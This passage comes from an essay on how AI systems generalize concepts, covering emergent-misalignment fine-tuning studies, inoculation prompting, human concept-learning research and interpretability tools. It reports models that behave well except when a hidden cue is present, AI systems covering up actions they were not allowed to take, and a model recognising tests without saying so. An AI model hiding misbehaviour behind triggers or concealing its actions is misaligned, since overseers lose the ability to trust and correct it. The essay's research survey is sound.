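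If this is right, changing the details of training shouldn't easily produce the narrow rule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried this by varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell as they fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice. When two runs fit the training data equally well, neither behaved meaningfully better on other subjects. This is weak support because, as they point out, all the runs may have reached the same solution.

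Another of their results is harder to explain by the simplicity of "behave badly". They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, even though "behave badly" is a poor description of highly rated chemistry answers. Some of the effect may come from further training of any kind, which can weaken what a model learned in safety training.

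### Rival explanations

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions that were farther from their fine-tuning data. A model that had simply learned "behave badly" should behave about equally badly on every subject. The researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They chose the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, which inflates the figure, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

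Models that Li and colleagues only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach something closer to "behave badly on questions like these", with an effect that fades gradually as questions become less similar to the training questions. This gradual fading fits the fact that many networks tend to learn functions that change slowly. It counts against the idea that the models learned one broad rule, but not against every explanation based on simplicity.

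The form of the training data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions that returned the same advice. Changes of this kind reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The rule "behave badly" fits both versions equally well, so its simplicity can't explain the difference.

They also questioned an earlier finding that different harmful datasets shift a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the medical direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.28%. If both datasets had taught the model the same general badness,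 removing the insecure-code direction should also have reduced misaligned answers.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that an irrelevant feature, answer length, can mislead researchers who try to reverse a model's misalignment. They misaligned a model by training it on risky financial advice, then realigned it with safe advice. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

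Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They scored the change in eight kinds of bad behavior on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The researchers suggest that Qwen3.8-27B changed so little because their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

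When these models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the data that started this research, their average misalignment rate on Betley's eight original questions was 0.00, although they became more discriminatory on other questions. What makes the broad rule easy to learn evidently depends on the model. Domingues and colleagues conclude that researchers still don't know why narrow training generalizes so broadly, partly because they have tested each explanation on different data and models.

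### Old names for birds

The broad rule can also be harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention.

The rules "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would" both fit the training data. The first is easier to state in full, because the second would require describing the beliefs and language of a whole period. But a language model has already learned much about that period from old books, so switching to that way of writing may take only a small change to its parameters, while confining the change to birds may take a larger one. The broad rule could therefore be simpler for this model, though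 not for a learner that hadn't been trained on old books.

Frequency could also explain the result. Most texts that use these names are old, and old texts also contain old views about inventions. A model that had learned this association might extend it to new questions without any preference for simple rules. In Bayesian terms, the broad rule would have a high prior probability because such writers are common in the model's training text. The bird experiment alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

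### Classifiers that disagree

If a network learns the wrong rule only because it prefers it, the network should still be able to learn the right one when something pushes it away from its first choice. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method that does this. Suppose that a network learns to recognize cows and camels from pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It could learn to recognize the animals or the backgrounds. Their method works in two stages:

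1. The network learns two classifiers at once. Both must label the training pictures correctly, but on a set of new, unlabeled pictures, their answers must be as close as possible to statistically independent.
2. A person labels a few new pictures on which the classifiers disagree, such as a cow in a desert. The method keeps the classifier that gets more of these right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, but the test also included waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. On its worst of the four combinations, their method was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained separately. On the pictures that join handwritten digits to vehicles, existing methods did no better than chance when the vehicle was the intended feature, while theirs was right more than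 75% of the time. A single label was enough to choose the better classifier.

These results partly support the diagnosis. The networks could learn the intended feature from the same labeled pictures, so the data didn't force them to use the other one. But the method did less well on photographs of faces, where it reached only 55% on the hardest group. A rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers could use group labels to adjust its settings.

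Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that results depend heavily on the unlabeled pictures. They compared Lee's method with D-BAT, which trains a second classifier to disagree with the first on every new picture. D-BAT works best when the unintended feature gives the wrong answer in all the new pictures, and Lee's method works best when that feature gives the right answer in half of them. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve it.

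Both methods search for a second rule that fits past use but differs from the first. They define that difference in different ways, and the toy table shows why the choice matters. Suppose the first classifier has learned "gave birth" and the new cases are the four in which C is "yes". If the second classifier must disagree with the first on all four, it has to be "provided the egg". If its answers must instead be independent of the first classifier's, and half of them must be "yes", four extensions qualify, including the California court's rule but not "provided the egg".

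Stuart Armstrong's group applied the two-stage approach to CoinRun. Their agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. An algorithm used these levels to produce two possible goals, which turned out to match going right and getting the coin. The agent could pursue both, or a person could look at one picture for each goal and choose between them. If the person chose the coin, the agent trained further on the new kind of level, rewarding itself according to that goal.

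| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal the person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that moved right without looking for anything. The person's choice gave the other agent one bit of information about what the designers meant, and it turned back for coins the standard agent ignored, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested the algorithm on only one game. It is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check why it found the right pair of goals.

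Anyone can tell whether a game is about coins, but some choices are harder. A method of this kind could have identified the two women in *Johnson v. Calvert* as the cases to ask about, but the court would still have had to decide how to label them.

### Inoculation prompting

Researchers can change what a model learns from existing examples without adding new cases. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to math problems. The model then tended to use both Spanish and capitals in other conversations. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test. The model then answered in English, often in capitals, although it learned the capitals less well than before. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish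 without capitals.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it speaks in general. To test this, they first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals. After that, the instruction "You are Alice" helped keep the model from learning to write in capitals in general, which it had not done before the model learned about Alice.

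The same technique reduces emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example became much less misaligned on other subjects but still wrote insecure code. The technique also worked when the training answers cheated on harmless tasks or expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. For insecure code, a more specific instruction that described the model's code as often containing a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention an error did not.

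The answers in the training data were the same with and without the instruction, so the instruction must have changed what the model learned from them. This is good evidence that the broad behavior depends on how the model accounts for the examples. A model that already follows instructions can produce bad code when told to be evil without becoming worse in general. But this explanation favors the smallest change to a particular model, which isn't necessarily the shortest rule.

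In a LessWrong post, *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, models were trained on harmful chat data with instructions that were merely strange. The models mostly misbehaved only on the subject of the training data or when the strange instruction was present. This fits poorly with Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, in which a meaningless string of characters did not help and an instruction had to describe the bad behavior. The training data differed, which may explain the conflict. A strange instruction may also make it easy for a model to learn a narrow rule that ties its bad behavior to the instruction.

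Such a boundary can hide bad behavior. Tan and colleagues found that several instructions could still make their treated models misbehave broadly. One was "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training and which doesn't ask for bad behavior on other subjects. They could not explain this. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which treated models passed the standard tests but became misaligned when the conversation contained certain cues. A model that behaves well except when given such a cue is following a grue-like candidate, and a test without the cue can't distinguish it from a model that always behaves well.

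## Whether people and AI systems find the same concepts simple

Someone who teaches an AI system a concept by example relies on the system to find the same concepts simple as she does. Whether it does depends partly on its ontology, its stock of basic categories, because a concept with a short description in one ontology can need a long one in another. Psychologists have measured which concepts are easy for people.

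### Six ways to sort eight things

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied how people learn to sort objects with three yes/no features into two groups of four. If we ignore which feature is which, and which value counts as "yes", there are six types of sorting. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and then type VI.

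The cognitive scientist Jacob Feldman offered an explanation in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). He wrote each type as a formula using only "and", "or" and "not", shortened it as much as he could, and measured its length by counting every appearance of a feature. For example, "A differs from C" has length 4 because it becomes "(A and not C) or (C and not A)".

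The toy table of mothers also has three features and eight cases, so its rules fall into the same types. A is giving birth, B is setting out to raise the child, and C is either giving birth or providing the egg, but not both.

| Type | Example | Feldman's length | Candidate for "natural mother" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | 1 | Gave birth |
| II | A differs from C | 4 | Provided the egg |
| III | B if C, otherwise A | 6 | The California court's rule |
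| IV | At least two of A, B and C | 6 | None fits past use |
| V | A, but reversed if B and C are both "yes" | 6 | Fits past use, but nobody proposed it |
| VI | An odd number of A, B and C | 10 | None fits past use |

Feldman then tested 41 types of concept with three or four features. His participants looked at drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For a species with four members, they had 20 seconds to study a screen that showed every amoeba, sorted into members and non-members. Then they classified each amoeba from memory. Their accuracy fell steadily as the concept's formula got longer.

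People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups, although swapping the groups doesn't change the length of the formula. This may be why people learn "A and B", which covers one case in four, more easily than "A or B", which covers three. Formula length and this effect together explained only about half the variation in accuracy, and Feldman thought that unknown strategies accounted for some of the rest.

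Two of his lengths are also too high, because finding the shortest formula is a very hard computational problem and he used approximate methods. The type III rule needs only four mentions of a feature ("B and C, or A and not C"), and the type IV rule needs only five ("A and (B or C), or B and C"). With these corrections, types II and III tie at four, although people find type III harder. Length is still a good guide to difficulty, but it no longer predicts the order of the six types exactly.

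The count also rests on the assumption that people think with "and", "or" and "not". If "differs from" were just as easy to use, type VI would take three mentions, as "A differs from B, differs from C", and it should be easier than type III. It is the hardest type, so people either lack this operation or find it hard to use. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this kind of reasoning on a large scale, comparing how people learned many concepts with what different sets of basic operations would predict. (This is Noah Goodman, not the Nelson Goodman who invented "grue".) People's answers fit a rich set of operations, including "all" and "some", better than a minimal one. The same researchers' *Beyond Boolean logic* (2017) reports that people can learn concepts that simple Boolean formulas can't express.

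Feldman's participants saw every case before the test, so he measured how easily people learn a complete extension, not how they extend an incomplete one. *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, by Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs, comes closer to measuring how people extend an incomplete one. Its model, which looks for short rules containing variables, matched how people generalized visual concepts much better than a similarity-based model did, even when the similarity-based model used visual features from a deep neural network.

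These results support the evidential reading, since they suggest that people who share a vocabulary will often settle on the same short rule, but they cover only artificial concepts. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) asked how far Feldman's result would extend to other kinds of concept. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also predicts how well people learn irregular categories along two continuous dimensions. Nobody has a complete list of the features behind a word like "mother", so nobody can write down the formulas for such a concept.

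Language models behave much like people on such tests. According to *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), how well they learn a concept from examples in a prompt correlates closely with how short its formula is. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4 saw labeled lists of yes/no features that fit both "the first feature is yes" and "at least two of these three features are yes". When the two rules gave different labels for a new list, GPT-4 applied the one-feature rule. When the examples fit only the majority rule, it applied that one.

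This is direct evidence for the predictive reading. But the experimenters chose the features, so they gave the model the same vocabulary a person would use. Outside such experiments, a system forms its own categories.

### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that many different minds in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts. If this is true, concepts that people find basic should usually be available to AI systems too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Babies must therefore have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word.

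The paper proves a limited version of the idea. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X1 and X2, such as two well-separated regions of a gas in a closed container. Each explains what the regions have in common by a latent variable, a quantity that they infer instead of observing directly. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).
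- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

Temperature comes close to meeting both. A thermometer in either region gives nearly the same reading, and once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about one region from the positions and speeds of the molecules in the other.

Suppose Bob makes the same predictions as Alice about X1 and X2, and his own latent also satisfies mediation. Then his latent determines hers. Bob's latent must contain everything the two regions have in common, or they wouldn't be independent given it. That includes the temperature, because it can be worked out from either region. So Bob can work out the temperature from his latent, even if he has never thought about temperature.

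Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use a complete description of the first region as his latent, because X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1, and he could do the same with the second region. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, each region alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually have the same majority, and knowing the majority in one leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

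The conditions are still hard to meet. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if each part alone determines the value of some quantity and the parts are independent of each other once that value is known.

The more serious limitation for the simplicity proposal is that Bob might need a very long program to extract the information in Alice's latent from his own. The theorem guarantees only that the information is there. Bob could store the temperature in encrypted form, for instance, and his latent would be just as natural as Alice's, because both conditions for naturalness concern only information. For the same reason, "grue or bleen, plus the date" is exactly as natural as "green or blue, plus the date". Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth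 will tend to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that carry the needed information. This is a reason to expect such systems to contain the information, but not to expect it in a form that people would find simple.

The theorem doesn't settle whether Johnson or Calvert is the mother either. Any two cells from the child reveal the same genome, and a midwife's memory and the hospital's records both show who gave birth. Each fact is roughly a natural latent over its own pair of observations, so an AI system might well have both concepts and still not know which of them people mean by "mother".

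### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Experiments also suggest that AI systems come to represent things in similar ways. A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and we can check whether two networks place the same items close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they assign between items become more alike. They propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

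Two papers from 2026 weaken the evidence considerably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures rise with the number of values in each embedding, even for unrelated embeddings. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of items many times to see what scores chance alone would produce. After they corrected for chance, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but networks still agreed significantly about which items are neighbors.

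Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is substantial. The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, it compared the ten nearest neighbors according to a vision model with the ten nearest according to a language model. In their version, the two lists shared 13.5% of their entries on average. When they added pictures and captions to bring the pool of possible neighbors to 15 million, the overlap fell to 0.8%. Pairs of models that both used text, or both used pictures, still shared 35% to 62% of neighbors.

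With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. With millions, it can be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. Agreement held up when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 pictures, so the models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 250 words. Recent language models didn't continue the trend toward closer agreement with vision models when the researchers ranked them by their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

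*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) did find evidence of convergence in systems that learn to predict how a visual scene will change, within limits that depend on the systems' architecture. But most of this research compares AI systems with one another, and two networks could converge on categories that people don't share. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* mentions human brains only in passing.

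Philosophers have also objected to the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but denies that this reveals a deeper reality they are converging toward. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about.

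For extending concepts, the loss of fine detail matters more than this dispute. Broad agreement between people and AI systems is enough for recognizing a car in a new color, but it may not be enough for a case like *Johnson v. Calvert*. Any sensible system would represent the two women in that case as similar, so a small difference in how it represents mothers could decide which of them it counts as a mother.

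### Human categories inside language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with people. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had rated, for instance, how typical a robin is of birds. For each of more than 40 models, they grouped the items by their embeddings and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best layers scored about 0.55.

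The models captured much less of the structure within a category. For example, people rate robins as more typical birds than penguins. For most models, these typicality ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with how close the item's embedding was to the category's.

The paper's best-known claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. It scores a way of grouping n items by

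L = complexity + β × distortion

where a lower score is better. Complexity is the information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is:

complexity = log2(n) − (1/n) × Σ n_c log2(n_c)

where n_c is the number of items in group c. Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Putting each item in its own group raises this to 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the center of its group. With β set to 1, the groups that came from the models always scored better than the human categories.

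This comparison favors the models. The groups came from k-means, a standard procedure for minimizing this distortion, and the distances were measured in the model's own space. People didn't form the category "furniture" to make it compact in a language model's embeddings. Adding bits to squared distances also requires a weight, β, and setting it to 1 is a choice. The result suggests that human categories aren't the most efficient way to divide up a model's space, as we would expect if the two ontologies differ somewhat. It doesn't show that models compress more than people in general.

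The other two findings don't depend on that score, but they are still limited. Shani and colleagues couldn't study closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their embeddings aren't public. A model's embeddings may also not reflect what it would answer if asked whether robins are typical birds. But BERT-large, a small model from 2018, matched human categories about as well as models 100 times its size, or better, which is evidence against the idea that larger models automatically move closer to human concepts.

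### Chess concepts that people lacked

Language models learn from human writing, so they can easily pick up human categories. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet it developed some concepts familiar to human players. The Decoder describes a study that compared the program's internal activity with about 100,000 human games and looked for concepts such as king safety and material advantage. During training, the program first learned the value of the pieces, then quickly learned a lot of basic opening knowledge.

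AlphaZero also had concepts that people didn't have. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted some of these from the network and turned each into a set of chess puzzles with solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each did better on puzzles of this kind after studying examples.

The experiment was very small, with only four people, but the result is encouraging. It suggests that people can understand a concept that is missing from human chess, and can learn it from examples. However, these were some of the best chess players in the world, and the researchers had looked for concepts that people could learn. AlphaZero may have other concepts that people couldn't learn from any set of puzzles.

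*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found a similar mixture within a single network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to how well it plays. The network seems to start from something like the human description of a position and move away from it as it computes a move.

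### When a human concept is long for the system

If ontologies differ, a concept that is basic for people can be a long, disjunctive rule for an AI system, as "grue" is for us. Suppose a system describes each woman by B, C and a feature Q, which is "yes" when an odd number of A, B and C are "yes". These features distinguish the same eight cases as before, but "gave birth" is now "an odd number of Q, B and C", which is type VI, and its length has gone from 1 to 10. "Provided the egg" is "Q differs from B", which has a length of 4.

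No shorter rule in this vocabulary fits past use. When a person who prefers short formulas and the system both apply the simplicity proposal correctly to the same four labeled cases, the person will count Anna Johnson as the mother and the system will count Crispina Calvert.

Q is contrived, and no real system is likely to use it. The two reporters in the vault example show how a more realistic difference could arise, since the translation gets longer as the predictor's categories become less like everyday objects. How much this matters probably depends on how a system learned. A language model is trained to predict when people will write "mother", which favors developing a short way to compute whatever governs their use of the word. That pressure is absent when a system learns mostly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did.

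A concept that takes a long description in the system's own categories also takes more labels to teach, because the system is likely to favor any shorter rule that fits the examples labeled so far. If people could see which categories a system was using, they could look for cases where its simplest rule and theirs give different answers, and label those.

### Reading a model's categories

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, once hoped to provide a complete account of these categories. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now concentrates more on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without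 writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading what they write. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, such as trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

One approach is to translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy produces a description of some internal activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its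 output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not honest or readable descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the concepts represented in a model's middle layers into words or pieces of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

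All these tools describe a model's categories in human words. They work best where people and the model already share categories, and are most likely to miss or mistranslate a category that no short phrase expresses. Even a correct readout can leave it unclear how the model extends a concept. If the word "mother" appears in the readout while a model processes a text about Crispina Calvert, this shows that the model has connected the word with her, but not whether the reason was her egg, her plans for the child or the court's decision.
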